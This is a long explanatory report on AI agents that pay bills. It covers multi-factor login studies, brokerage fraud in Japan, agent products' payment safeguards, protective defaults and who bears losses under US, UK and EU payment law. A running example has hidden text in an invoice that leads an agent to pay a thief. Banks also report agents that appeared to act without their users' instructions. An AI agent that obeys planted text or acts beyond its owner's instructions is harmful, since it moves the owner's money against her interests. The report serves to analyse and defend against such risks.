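Kim, Google's director of account security, reported a 50% drop in compromised accounts among the people for whom Google had switched on a second login step. This could be a comparison of the same people before and after the change, in which case attacks on them may have become rarer for other reasons. 9to5Google instead reported a comparison with people who were not enrolled, who may have differed from the start because Google decided whom to enrol. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* notes that the company did not disclose how many accounts were compromised. A large benefit is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

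Microsoft found a much larger effect for multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity over five months in 2022. Specialists checked which accounts intruders had entered, and the researchers used a random sample to scale the results up to all accounts. They estimated that intruders entered 1.0071% of accounts without multi-factor login and 0.0079% of those with it, a 99.22% lower risk.

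Organisations choose whether to require multi-factor login, and those that do probably take other precautions too. A second test partly avoids this problem. It covered 7,861 accounts with multi-factor login where the researchers could confirm that attackers had tried to use a leaked password. The extra proof stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with about 1% for Microsoft's own app. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells login services.

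Microsoft measured how well the extra step works for accounts that have it, while Google measured what happened after switching it on for people who hadn't asked for it. Some of those people may have turned it off. Google was also already challenging suspicious logins on ordinary accounts, so there was less left for the extra step to prevent. A default for agents is likely to produce a result closer to Google's than Microsoft's.

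A passkey resists phishing better than a code because it works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page has nothing to collect. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025) reports a 12-week roll-out to 1,200 employees in which nobody lost an account. That result means little, since at Microsoft's estimated rates 1,200 people with ordinary multi-factor login would almost certainly have lost none either. The more interesting result is that helpdesk requests fell from 12.8 to 0.6 per 100 users a week, which suggests that a safer login can also be less trouble. Even so, people have been slow to adopt passkeys by choice, although passkey logins doubled in data from the password manager Dashlane (Muncaster, 2026, *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*).

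### Compulsory login in Japan

In 2025, Japan's brokerage industry stopped leaving multi-factor login up to customers. Early that year, criminals hijacked thousands of online brokerage accounts, sold the customers' holdings, and bought thinly traded shares that the criminals already owned, to manipulate the price (Kirui, 2025, *Japan's Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May*). By 14 May, 74 brokerages had made multi-factor login mandatory (The Japan Times, 2025). In October, Japan's Financial Services Agency amended its guidelines to require a phishing-resistant form of it.

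Monthly unauthorised logins in 金融庁's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026) rose from 144 in January 2025 to 5,484 in April, then fell to 325 in September and 160 in June 2026. These are before-and-after counts with no comparison group, so some of the fall may reflect the end of an unusual wave of attacks.

Some criminals also changed targets. Rakuten Securities told The Japan Times that it had seen no unauthorised logins in the two weeks since strengthening its security. But the number of firms with unauthorised trades rose from 10 in April to 16 in May, and Kirui reported that the regulator believed attackers were moving from large firms to smaller ones. A default at one company may protect its customers partly by sending criminals elsewhere, which is a reason to apply it across an industry.

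Criminals have since found ways around passkeys. Unauthorised logins fell to 18 in July 2026 but rose to 168 in October, according to FORSMILE's *【証券会社から「パスキーの必須化」「お取引制限」のメールが届いたら】リンクは開かず、ブックマークか公式アプリで確認する* (2026). In *SBI証券、Google・Appleアカウント乗っ取り経由で不正ログイン・取引の疑い*, 三村 (2026) reports that SBI Securities suspects criminals phished some customers' Google or Apple accounts and used the passkeys and password notes stored there. The brokerage's login may have worked as designed while intruders used credentials stolen from another service.

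The switch to passkeys also gave criminals a new pretext for phishing. FORSMILE lists fake emails from brokers with subject lines about passkeys becoming mandatory, though nobody has shown that these emails caused October's rise. Jadhav (2026), in *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises*, describes similar messages that tricked people into authorising an attacker's access. Customers have to register passkeys themselves, by following instructions that a criminal can imitate. A default that the company switches on itself requires no such instructions.

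### What agents switch on today

A perfect login would not have stopped the thief who sent the heating invoice, because the thief never logged in. The agent already had its owner's permission to use the account. The agent's developer or the owner's bank can still take the same approach, by turning on a protection once for every customer and leaving it on.

The firmest limit on money is in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, the agent may not make purchases or financial transactions, regardless of the user's settings. Anthropic's support pages add that it cannot create accounts or execute trades. However, the *Claude in Chrome* product page lists purchases and financial actions among those that require the user's approval. A buyer cannot tell from these descriptions whether the extension blocks purchases or asks for approval first.

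Anthropic has loosened other settings. The 2025 pilot could not open financial sites at all, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, and attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time with the safeguards on. Anthropic explains in its safety guide that the current version asks before opening such sites and that its side panel starts in a mode that approves actions automatically. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic credits better defences against prompt injection for its confidence in releasing the extension widely. It still advises people not to use the extension for banking.

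Notebookcheck reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT's cloud browser asks by default before opening each new site, though users can loosen this setting. The browser does not use the owner's saved passwords, but it keeps its own login cookies, the small files that let a site recognise someone who has already logged in. A thief who copies one can enter the account without a password or a second factor. According to OpenAI, the agent in its Atlas browser pauses on bank sites to make sure the user is watching. Users can also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent starts with no access to their accounts. Google's Task mode limits purchases with the spending caps mentioned earlier.

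How a developer enforces a limit matters as much as whether it is on. AARP told its older readers that OpenAI had trained an earlier ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers. Such training is weaker than it sounds, because attackers try to deceive the same model that has to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum recommends placing limits outside the agent's reasoning, where planted text cannot override them. A bank, for example, could enforce them in its own payment system.

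The approvals that Anthropic and OpenAI describe depend mainly on the website or the type of action, and neither company mentions a check on who receives the money. Much of the remaining protection falls to the owner. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, recommends giving an agent read-only access and a separate account with a limited balance, and setting up real-time alerts. These measures are only advice for now, though all three could be defaults.

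### Seven defaults and the $1,800 invoice

The table shows how each of seven possible defaults would handle the invoice with the hidden change of bank details, if that default were the only one in place and the agent could not switch it off.

| Default | Does it stop the theft? | Cost to an honest user | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Yes, unless she pays the false account herself | She makes every payment | Leaks of private data, if the agent can still send messages |
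| No stored passwords | No | Logging in now and then | Anything the agent does while logged in |
| Spending limit | Only if it is below $1,800 | A limit that low also blocks the real bill | Small or repeated thefts |
| Approval of new payees | Yes, if she checks the account number with the firm | A question when a payee is new or changes bank | Fraud through an account she has already approved |
| Delay on unusual transfers | Only if someone notices in time | Some genuine payments arrive late | Thefts that nobody suspects until later |
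| Alert to a trusted contact | Only if the contact acts before the money leaves | Some privacy, and the contact's time | Thefts by the contact |
| Full activity log | No | Almost no time, but a record of private activity | Everything, until someone reads it |

An agent with read-only access, which looks like the safest setting, can still do damage by passing on a false fact. If it tells the user that the heating firm has a new account number, she may type that number into her bank's website herself. She would have a better chance than the agent of catching the change only if she opened the invoice, where the visible text shows the usual number.

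A spending limit would block both the thief and the heating firm or neither, because both ask for $1,800. It is more useful for capping losses. With a separate account that never holds more than $2,000, she could still lose the full $1,800, but not her savings.

Requiring approval for new payees suits this theft best because the account number is the one thing the thief has to change. The check should compare account numbers, since the thief can copy the firm's name, and it should run at the bank, where the hidden text can't influence it. The bank should also tell her to ring the firm on a number from an earlier bill, because the number on the new invoice may be the thief's.

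This check also takes little of her time, because the agent pays all her familiar bills without asking. If two of the firms she pays change banks in a year, ringing both takes ten minutes, which is worth $2.50. Her expected loss in the invented example based on Herley's rule was $3.60 a year, so the check is worth her time if it stops at least 70% of such thefts.

Confirming accounts would be more of a nuisance for the two-person business. If it pays 20 new or changed accounts a month and spends five minutes confirming each, the check takes 20 hours a year. The partners might reasonably apply it only to larger sums and accept an occasional small loss.

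A delay alone works badly, because the woman suspects nothing until the heating firm's reminder arrives weeks later. An alert alone may reach her daughter after the money has gone, though a quick call to the bank could still get it frozen. The two work much better together, because the bank holds the $1,800 for a day and tells the daughter it is going to an account her mother has never paid before, so the daughter can ask about it before the money leaves.

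Afterwards, the log can show that the account number came from an email and not from the woman, whether the agent sent anything else, and which other bills it paid that week. A protective default would keep the log for some months even if she deletes the task.

Passwords turn out to matter least for this theft, because the agent paid the thief with access it was supposed to have.

### Lost usefulness and disabled settings

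A personal agent is of little use if it asks about everything or can do nothing. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that restricting an agent's scope can make it less usable. It also discusses permissions that an agent receives for one task and loses immediately afterwards. These work well for booking a flight but badly for a daily job, such as updating a calendar from an inbox. Someone who has to restore an agent's access every month so it can pay bills may stop using it or look for a product with fewer safeguards.

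People can switch a default off, so its benefit depends on how many keep it. Suppose a strict check stops 90% of thefts but half of users turn it off. If those users face the same risk as everyone else, the check prevents 45% of thefts overall. A milder check that stops 70% of thefts would prevent 63% overall if nine in ten users kept it. The strict check could prevent less than 45%, because the users who turn it off may be those who most often pay strangers.

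These numbers are a reason to prefer checks that rarely interrupt the user. Someone who is asked about only two changed accounts a year has little reason to turn the check off, and may still notice each question.

A scammer on the phone may persuade someone to loosen the setting, perhaps by claiming that it is blocking a refund. The developer or bank could apply stricter settings immediately but delay looser ones by a day. The owner could still change the setting, but the scammer would have to keep her convinced until the next day. The delay would also protect against an agent that raises its own spending cap, if the bank enforces it.

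A restriction that the owner can't turn off needs a better reason than her own good, such as preventing harm to other people. A criminal who takes over a mailbox can send false invoices to everyone its owner knows, and a hijacked YouTube channel can show a scam to thousands of viewers. When a bank refunds a loss, its other customers may eventually pay for it. A ban on paying an unfamiliar plumber $80 from one's own account is harder to justify, because a mistake would cost only the owner, and not much.

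### Age and disability

A developer might respond to the fraud statistics by giving everyone over 70 the strictest settings. This would make some older customers safer, but it would also treat a retired accountant who checks every statement as less competent than a 25-year-old who never looks at one, and the complaint figures do not support that judgement. Having a machine require permission before she can spend her own money is also a harm in itself, even if she can get it in ten seconds.

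Protective defaults may take away disabled people's access to basic services as well as their dignity. If a blind man relies on an agent to read his post aloud and pay his bills, a read-only default stops it from paying the bills and leaves him with the reading, which other software may already do. A safeguard that requires him to watch the screen could shut him out of his bank's website. Someone who types slowly may run out of time to answer a prompt. A person who depends on the agent to order groceries can go hungry because of a delay that a neighbour with a car would hardly notice.

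Such people could avoid the safeguards by not using an agent, but they would often have to ask another person to do the task. Giving a carer a bank card and its PIN also has risks. A fair test of a default compares it with what the person would do otherwise, which may be less safe than using the agent.

Passkeys raise a similar problem. Japanese brokerages are pressing customers to register passkeys and may refuse to compensate those who have not, according to *｢パスキー未登録なら補償しない可能性｣証券会社が利用者に迫る認証強化､登録時こそ狙われる新たなフィッシングの盲点* (塚越, 2026). Customers who find the set-up confusing or have no suitable phone could then lose both the protection and the compensation. Before a company penalizes a customer for declining a safeguard, it should offer one that the customer can use.

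Limits based on the risk of each payment avoid most of the insult because they apply to everyone and depend on the amount, the payee and whether the payment can be reversed. They also interrupt fewer honest people. Suppose 1,000 customers over 70 each make 20 payments a year above $500, and two have money stolen as in the example. A rule that delays all those payments holds up about 10,000 genuine ones for each theft. If only two of each customer's payments go to unfamiliar accounts, delaying just those holds up about 1,000 per theft and still catches both. This rule would also protect younger customers.

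Risk-based limits can still burden some users more than others. A migrant who sends money to relatives abroad, or a woman who has just left her husband and is paying a new landlord, makes the kind of payments that look unusual. They need a quick way to confirm a genuine payment, by speech or telephone as well as on a screen, and someone to appeal to when the system keeps blocking their payments.

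For people who want more help, a trusted contact is less intrusive than a rule about age because they choose the contact themselves. The woman could name her daughter while setting up the agent and decide which payments trigger an alert. Her daughter would see the amount and that the payee is new, but not her mother's email or balance. The daughter might be able to extend a delay by a day, but not to move money or block a payment for good. The mother could replace her at any time.

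Choosing in advance matters most for someone whose judgement may decline. A woman in the early stages of dementia can decide whom she trusts, but later she may not recognise that she needs help. If she could cancel the arrangement instantly, a scammer could talk her into it, so the one-day wait for looser settings should also apply to cancelling.

Relatives also commit fraud, and a dishonest son would learn from an alert when his mother is spending money. She could name a friend or a solicitor instead, or two people who each receive the alert. A person with nobody to name would still have the delay and the check on new payees, but the bank would have to make the phone call itself.

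## Authorisation: the legal test that decides who pays

If these protections fail and the $1,800 is gone, whether the woman's bank must refund her depends mainly on whether she authorised the payment. A bank's job is to pay out a customer's money when she orders it to, so if she gave the order, a refund would make the bank pay for her mistake. If she didn't, the bank has paid a stranger and still owes her the money.

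This test works reasonably well when either the customer or a thief gives the order. The customer bears the risk of sending money to the wrong person, and the bank bears the risk of acting on an order that didn't come from the customer. An agent splits what used to be one decision into two. In March, the woman decides that the agent may pay her bills. In November, the agent decides to send $1,800 to a particular account. She made the first decision and knew nothing of the second, and the people who wrote payment law never had to say which of them counts as authorisation.

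### Limits on an American customer's loss

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the rule that implements it, cover most electronic payments from personal bank accounts, including debit card purchases and online bill payments. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

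The law limits how much a customer can lose to such a transfer, and the limit depends on how soon she reports it. The table follows the current eCFR text of *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*.

| When she tells the bank | The most she can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft of her card or password | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank's sending a statement that shows the first theft | $500 |
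| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for the earlier thefts, and the whole of any theft after the 60 days and before her report |

In the second and third rows, the bank can charge her for the later thefts only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented them. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives an example. A thief steals a debit card on 1 January, and its owner finds out the same day. The thief takes $100 on 2 January and $600 on 6 January. The bank sends a statement on 30 January, the thief takes another $400 on 10 April, and the owner calls the bank the next day. The owner can owe $900, made up of $50 of the first $100, $450 of the $600 and all of the last $400.

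A customer who doesn't know about a theft is better off. Suppose a thief uses the woman's leaked password to take $1,800 on 3 March. The bank sends her statement on 31 March, and she spots the payment and calls on 20 April. She didn't know about the leak before then, so she owes at most $50. But if she overlooks the payment and still hasn't called when the thief takes another $1,800 on 10 June, she can owe $1,850.

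Her own carelessness does not raise these limits. Even a customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps the same protection, according to Benton, a regulations specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Someone else, such as her daughter, can report the theft for her, although the bank may ask for proof that the daughter is acting on her behalf. The 60-day reporting period is a greater problem for people with agents, because it starts when the bank sends the statement, even if the statement goes to an inbox that only the agent reads. A bank must allow more time in extenuating circumstances, but the official examples are a stay in hospital and extended travel.

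### When the customer has given someone access

These limits apply only to unauthorised payments, and an exception in Regulation E takes many payments by agents out of that category. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it a card, code or other means of access to her account, unless she had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers.

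Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who lends a relative her card for $50 of groceries is fully liable even if the relative ignores her instructions and withdraws $500. The law treats this as a matter between her and the relative because the bank could not have known about the $50 limit.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* applies the same reasoning to AI. The law firm, which represents many financial technology companies, considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". In its view, a customer who gives an agent her credentials to make payments is responsible for what follows, even when the agent goes beyond what she intended.

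That is probably right when the agent simply makes a mistake. It is less certain when a thief has deceived the agent, because the rule depends on who started the payment, and there are at least three possible answers:

- The woman started it. The agent is a tool, like a web browser, and she set it to work. The transfer is authorised.
- The agent's developer started it. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent itself doesn't qualify, but the company that runs it does. The woman gave that company access, so the exception applies and the loss is hers.
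- The thief started it. The thief chose the amount and the account and used the agent to carry out the order. The woman never gave the thief any means of access, so the transfer is unauthorised and she owes at most $50.

The case for the third answer rests on a comparison with malicious software. If a criminal's program took over the woman's browser while she was logged in and sent $1,800, few people would say she had authorised the payment. Hidden text that takes over her agent does much the same thing.

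The banks can reply that if she had given a human bookkeeper access to her account and a false invoice had deceived the bookkeeper, the payment would be authorised, and her complaint would be against the bookkeeper or the thief. An agent that reads invoices and decides whether to pay them looks more like a bookkeeper than like a browser. The wording of the exception favours the banks, but their comparison is weaker if she allowed payments only to accounts she had confirmed, because the thief then got the agent to do something it had no permission to do. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

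In a lawsuit, the bank would have to prove that the transfer was authorised. This helps a customer whose password was stolen, but less so if her own agent made the payment, because the bank can show that she gave the agent access. She would need the developer's records to show that the account number came from a stranger's email.

Disconnecting the agent in its own settings, or telling the developer to stop, does not notify the bank, so the woman could easily fail to end the exception. If the agent still has her password, the bank can treat any further payments it makes as authorised until she calls. Because many banks can't tell an agent's payments from the customer's, calling may not help much unless she also changes the password.

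### Credentials obtained by fraud

Under the commentary on Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery, so a customer who is tricked into giving a criminal her password is still protected. In 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this rule to phishing in published answers to banks' questions. If a caller poses as the bank, persuades a customer to read out a login code and uses it to move her money, the transfer is unauthorised.

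This protection still stands in the commentary, which is part of the regulation, so the CFPB would need a formal rulemaking to change it. The published answers are less secure. They only explain the rule and bind nobody, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general retreat from guidance. A customer is therefore safer relying on the commentary.

For agents, the rule distinguishes fake products from genuine ones. If a criminal collects passwords through an app that imitates a well-known agent, they were obtained by fraud and the bank must refund the stolen money. If the woman gives her password to a genuine agent that later follows a thief's instructions, the rule does not obviously help her, because she gave the password willingly to an honest company.

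### Credit cards, wires and business accounts

The woman would have a second argument if the agent had paid by credit card. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit her liability for unauthorised use of the card to $50. But a use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the customer's conduct made it reasonable to believe the person was acting for her. Goodwin notes that apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

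Even if the payment was authorised, she can dispute a card charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A thief who posed as the heating firm would have delivered nothing. The card company would have to investigate and, if she was right, credit her account. It would then try to recover the money from the merchant, who usually bears such losses. The right to dispute a charge protects her only if the bill can be paid by card, and a thief who sends a false invoice will generally ask for a bank transfer.

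The right to dispute a purchase also helps when no criminal is involved. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight which meets all of its user's instructions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user never said that the connection had to be possible, because a human assistant would have known. It is unclear whether the user authorised that ticket. Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Those records could settle what the user asked for, but they would not cover requirements the user assumed and never stated.

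The two-person business has much less protection. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Business payment orders fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

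If the partners give their agent the password and let it read the codes, every payment it makes passes the procedure. They could instead agree with the bank that a new payee needs approval from both of them on their own phones. The bank could not then hold them to an $1,800 transfer that only the agent had approved, at least under this rule. Article 4A also governs wire transfers from personal accounts, according to Goodwin, so the woman's rights depend partly on which payment method her agent picks.

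### The United Kingdom: two routes to a refund

British customers can get money back in two ways. The first is a refund of payments they did not authorise. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it. As RUSI explains, she can consent in advance without approving each payment, so a bank can argue that she consented to the heating payment when she allowed the agent to pay her bills.

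It is hard to decide how much she consented to. Permission to pay existing suppliers using bank details she has checked is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay, and the rules do not specify which a customer gives when she sets up an agent. If she ticked a box for "pay my regular bills", she can reasonably say that a stranger's account was not included. If the box read "pay invoices that arrive by email", the bank has the better argument. The developer's setup wording could therefore decide whether she gets $1,800 back.

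Under British law, the bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment. It can charge the customer up to £35 in some cases, and the whole amount if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her login details. The bank has to prove the fraud or gross negligence, and showing that someone used her password is not necessarily enough. Unlike American law, British law takes serious carelessness into account, and a bank might well argue that giving an unvetted agent her password was grossly negligent.

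The second route is compulsory reimbursement for authorised payment scams, which began in October 2024 and covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. The rules define a scam as dishonest conduct that manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer" into sending money to someone they did not mean to pay. The thief who sent the heating invoice deceived the woman's agent, but had not deceived the woman herself when the money was sent.

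She could reply that the agent was acting for her, so whoever deceived it deceived her. This argument fits the purpose of the rules but stretches their wording. As RUSI argues, a payment like this may be too authorised for the first route and not human enough for the second. If she had read a false account number on the invoice and typed it into her bank's website herself, she would usually qualify for reimbursement. She could lose that protection by leaving the job to an agent, even though she was no more careless.

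The courts have not filled this gap. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank generally has no duty to question a payment that its customer has clearly ordered, even if a fraudster deceived her into ordering it. But the court said a bank should check before paying if the order comes from someone acting for the customer and the bank has reason to suspect that person of defrauding her. Neither rule fits an AI agent well, because the agent acts for its owner but isn't trying to defraud her.

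### The European Union

The British regulations come from the EU's current law, the second Payment Services Directive, which has the same test of consent. A customer usually bears at most €50 of an unauthorised payment, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. She has no general right to a refund of a payment that a scammer tricked her into authorising.

European banks must also ask for two proofs of identity for most online payments and tie them to the exact amount and payee. They may skip this for payees the customer has put on a list of trusted accounts. An agent could therefore pay the heating firm's usual account without the bank asking her, while a payment to a new account would normally trigger a request on her phone. If the bank skips the check and the payment was unauthorised, she bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. The check gives little protection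 if the agent can read and enter the code.

In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which does not yet apply. It would require banks to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. It would also treat a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster starts or changes it. A court could find that a fraudster who plants hidden text with a new account number "changes" the payment. That finding would give the woman a clearer claim than she has in Britain or the United States.

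### Five cases

The table applies the American and British rules to five losses from a personal bank account. It shows whether the customer or her bank probably bears each loss, leaving aside any claim against the agent's maker.

| What happens | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The woman tells the agent to pay $180 and it pays $1,800 | The customer, because she gave the agent access | Unclear: she consented to a smaller payment, and there was no scam |
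| The agent obeys hidden text in an invoice and pays a thief | Probably the customer, unless a court decides that the thief started the payment | Unclear by either route |
| The agent's developer leaks her password and a thief logs in with it | The bank, apart from $50 if she reports it promptly | The bank, unless it proves gross negligence |
| A scammer persuades her to tell the agent to pay | The customer, because she ordered the payment | Usually the bank, under the scam rules |
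| Her daughter sets up the agent with her password, and it pays a thief | Probably the customer if she agreed to the agent; disputed if she didn't | Depends first on whether she agreed, or the daughter had legal authority to agree for her |

A misread order often costs nothing, since an honest heating firm will return an overpayment of $1,620. The money is harder to recover if the agent pays the wrong person or buys something the seller won't take back. In Britain, a bank must make reasonable efforts to retrieve money sent to the wrong account number, but it doesn't have to succeed.

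The customer's legal position is strongest in both countries when her password is leaked, although this might seem to be the case where she took the greatest risk. She gave the password to the developer, not to the thief who made the payment.

In the fourth case, the outcome under American law depends on what the scammer asks for. If he persuades her to reveal her password and then moves the money himself, he has obtained her means of access by fraud and the bank must refund her. If he persuades her to have the agent send the money, she has ordered the payment and the bank owes her nothing under Regulation E. The lie and the loss are the same either way, but the bank's fraud department may ask her in detail about who sent the money.

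In the daughter's case, the evidence may be painful for the family to give. Suppose the mother gave her daughter the password to check the balance, and the daughter then gave it to an agent without asking. To get her money back, the mother may have to tell the bank that her daughter acted without permission. If she says instead that she was glad of the help, she supports the bank's argument that the payments were authorised. A power of attorney, a document that lets one person make decisions for another, would make the daughter's authority clear, but it could also make the agent's payments count as the mother's.

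### The banks' response in late 2026

American banks acted without waiting for courts to decide these questions. Official guidance gave them little help because federal banking agencies had spent the year leaving agents out of it, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). In September, the month Meta launched its Muse assistant, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite course.

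Banks first restricted agents in October. JPMorgan Chase said on its quarterly results call that it would block agents from customers' accounts until it had built its own tools to protect them. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer", according to RUSI. On 14 October, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for the payments they make. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported on 19 October that Citi did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers could still share read-only data through certain approved providers.

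Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major banks had detected agents in customers' accounts. The customers had usually shared their passwords, although most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions from their users. Mills's sources also said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, while the bank's spokesperson said it had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* covered the findings the next day. By the end of the month, JPMorgan had blocked agents that logged in with customers' credentials.

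Citi changed its online agreement in the week of 16 November. A customer who gives an outside AI tool access to their accounts is now responsible for what happens through it, and for what hackers do if the tool is hacked or leaks the customer's credentials, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch reporting. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) describes the new terms as treating everything the agent does as the customer's own act. PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. The banks said they would not reverse even mistaken payments started by automated assistants.

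Citi exempted its own agents, so customers can use them without taking on this extra liability. The exemption can reasonably be defended because Citi can test its own agents, limit what they do and read their logs, which it can't do with outside agents. But it also gives customers a reason to prefer Citi's agents, whether or not they are safer. The exemption suggests that a bank is willing to carry the risk of an agent's mistakes when it controls the agent.

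Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, the bank tells customers that it has "clarified" what applies when they use an outside AI tool to access their accounts, and that they accept the new agreement by continuing to use its online services. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), citing Wired, reports that if a customer gives an agent login details or permission to make transactions, the bank treats the agent's transactions as approved by her, even if the agent misunderstands her or exceeds its limits. The bank also has no duty to check whether the agent's instructions are valid. Unlike the reported Citi terms, the clause has an explicit exception where consumer protection law provides otherwise.

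Regulators had privately welcomed the October restrictions, according to Albu, though officials thought the law might need clarifying. They seem to have been less comfortable with the November terms, which only decide who pays for a theft, whereas blocking an agent may prevent one. In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable.

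### The banks' reasons

Banks often cannot tell who is giving the orders. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish one agent from another, or an agent with its user's permission from one that had gone rogue. Such a bank cannot enforce the limits a customer sets for an agent, because it never learns what they are. It also did not choose the agent, and the customer broke the bank's rules by sharing the password.

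Blocking agents also reduces a bank's legal risk. Under Regulation E, a bank counts as notified once it knows of circumstances that suggest an unauthorised transfer may be about to happen. If it sees an unfamiliar agent operating in an account and does nothing, it may be unable to hold the customer responsible for reporting a subsequent theft late.

Bank of America wants a human to approve money that leaves an account, and told CNBC that it was working with agent providers so that customers could trace money moved by agents. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, compared technology companies to "children with a new toy" and said that developers should bear the cost of their agents' accidents. His argument supports sparing PNC the loss, but not making the customer bear it until the developer pays.

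Banks also have their own money at stake, because agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%, while the average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. The investment firm Apollo, cited by Albu, estimates that paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings.

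The banks' interests therefore differ from their customers', although the banks would have reason to worry about shared passwords even if deposits never moved. A customer with $10,000 in an average checking account earns $10 a year, and an agent that moved it to an account paying 3.3% would earn her $330. The $320 she forgoes is far more than the $3.60 a year that the heating fraud costs her on average in the earlier invented example. She could move the money herself, but the low rates persist because many people never do.

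Most banks already allow read-only access or plan to allow it. This addresses the security concern better than the commercial one, because an agent that can only see a customer's balance cannot send her money to a thief but can still tell her every month how much interest she is missing.

### Whether a bank can write its own rule

Federal law limits these terms. Under 15 U.S.C. 1693l, part of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, no agreement may waive a right that the Act gives a consumer. Benton notes that a bank also cannot use an agreement to impose more liability for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. An agreement can only improve the customer's position. Many banks have done this through the card networks, which typically promise that customers will pay nothing for unauthorised debit card purchases, with some exclusions.

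How much this helps depends on what went wrong. If the agent misread an order, the customer loses almost no protection under the new terms. She gave the agent access, so the exception in Regulation E probably already made her liable, and Wells Fargo can fairly call its clause a clarification.

If a thief steals the customer's password from the developer and uses it to move money, however, the transfer is unauthorised because she never gave him access. She owes at most $50 if she reports it in time. A clause that makes her responsible for the whole loss conflicts with the Act, so a court should refuse to enforce it. Citi might argue that a customer who accepts its terms and then shares her password has authorised whatever follows, so she has not waived any rights. But the test under Regulation E is whether the thief had actual authority, and she gave him none. If a bank could define a theft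 as an authorised payment, it could do the same to a customer who writes her PIN on her card, and the $50 limit would no longer protect customers.

The case between these two is a hack in which criminals take control of the agent on the developer's servers and make it send the money. The bank would say that the payment came from the company to which the customer gave access. She would say that the criminals started the payment and that the agent was only their instrument. This is the same dispute as over the injected invoice, but her argument is stronger here because the criminals control the system directly and nobody on her side decides anything. The ban on waivers does not resolve the dispute, because it protects whatever rights she has and the parties disagree about whether she has any.

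Even an invalid clause can save a bank money, because a customer who reads that she is responsible for losses to hackers may never ask for a refund. If she does ask, the bank still has to investigate, normally within ten business days, or within 45 days if it credits the disputed sum to her account in the meantime. To get the full benefit of these rules, she should report the payment as unauthorised, explicitly ask for an investigation, and not accept the new terms as a final answer. She has a year to sue, and the bank must pay her lawyer's fees if she wins, but few people would sue a bank over $1,800 when they still need it for their pension.

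The partners in the two-person business can't make even this argument, because the Act does not cover their account. A clause that makes them responsible for a hacked agent probably binds them within the limits of Article 4A, so they need to read it before they connect an agent.

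## What developers and sellers of agents owe their users

If the bank refuses to refund the $1,800, the woman can turn to the company that made the agent. That company chose the model, the default settings and the wording of the approval prompts, and it is much easier to find than the thief. But the terms of service she accepted make her responsible for what the agent does.

### Terms of service

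The table compares terms for American consumers, drawn from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025).

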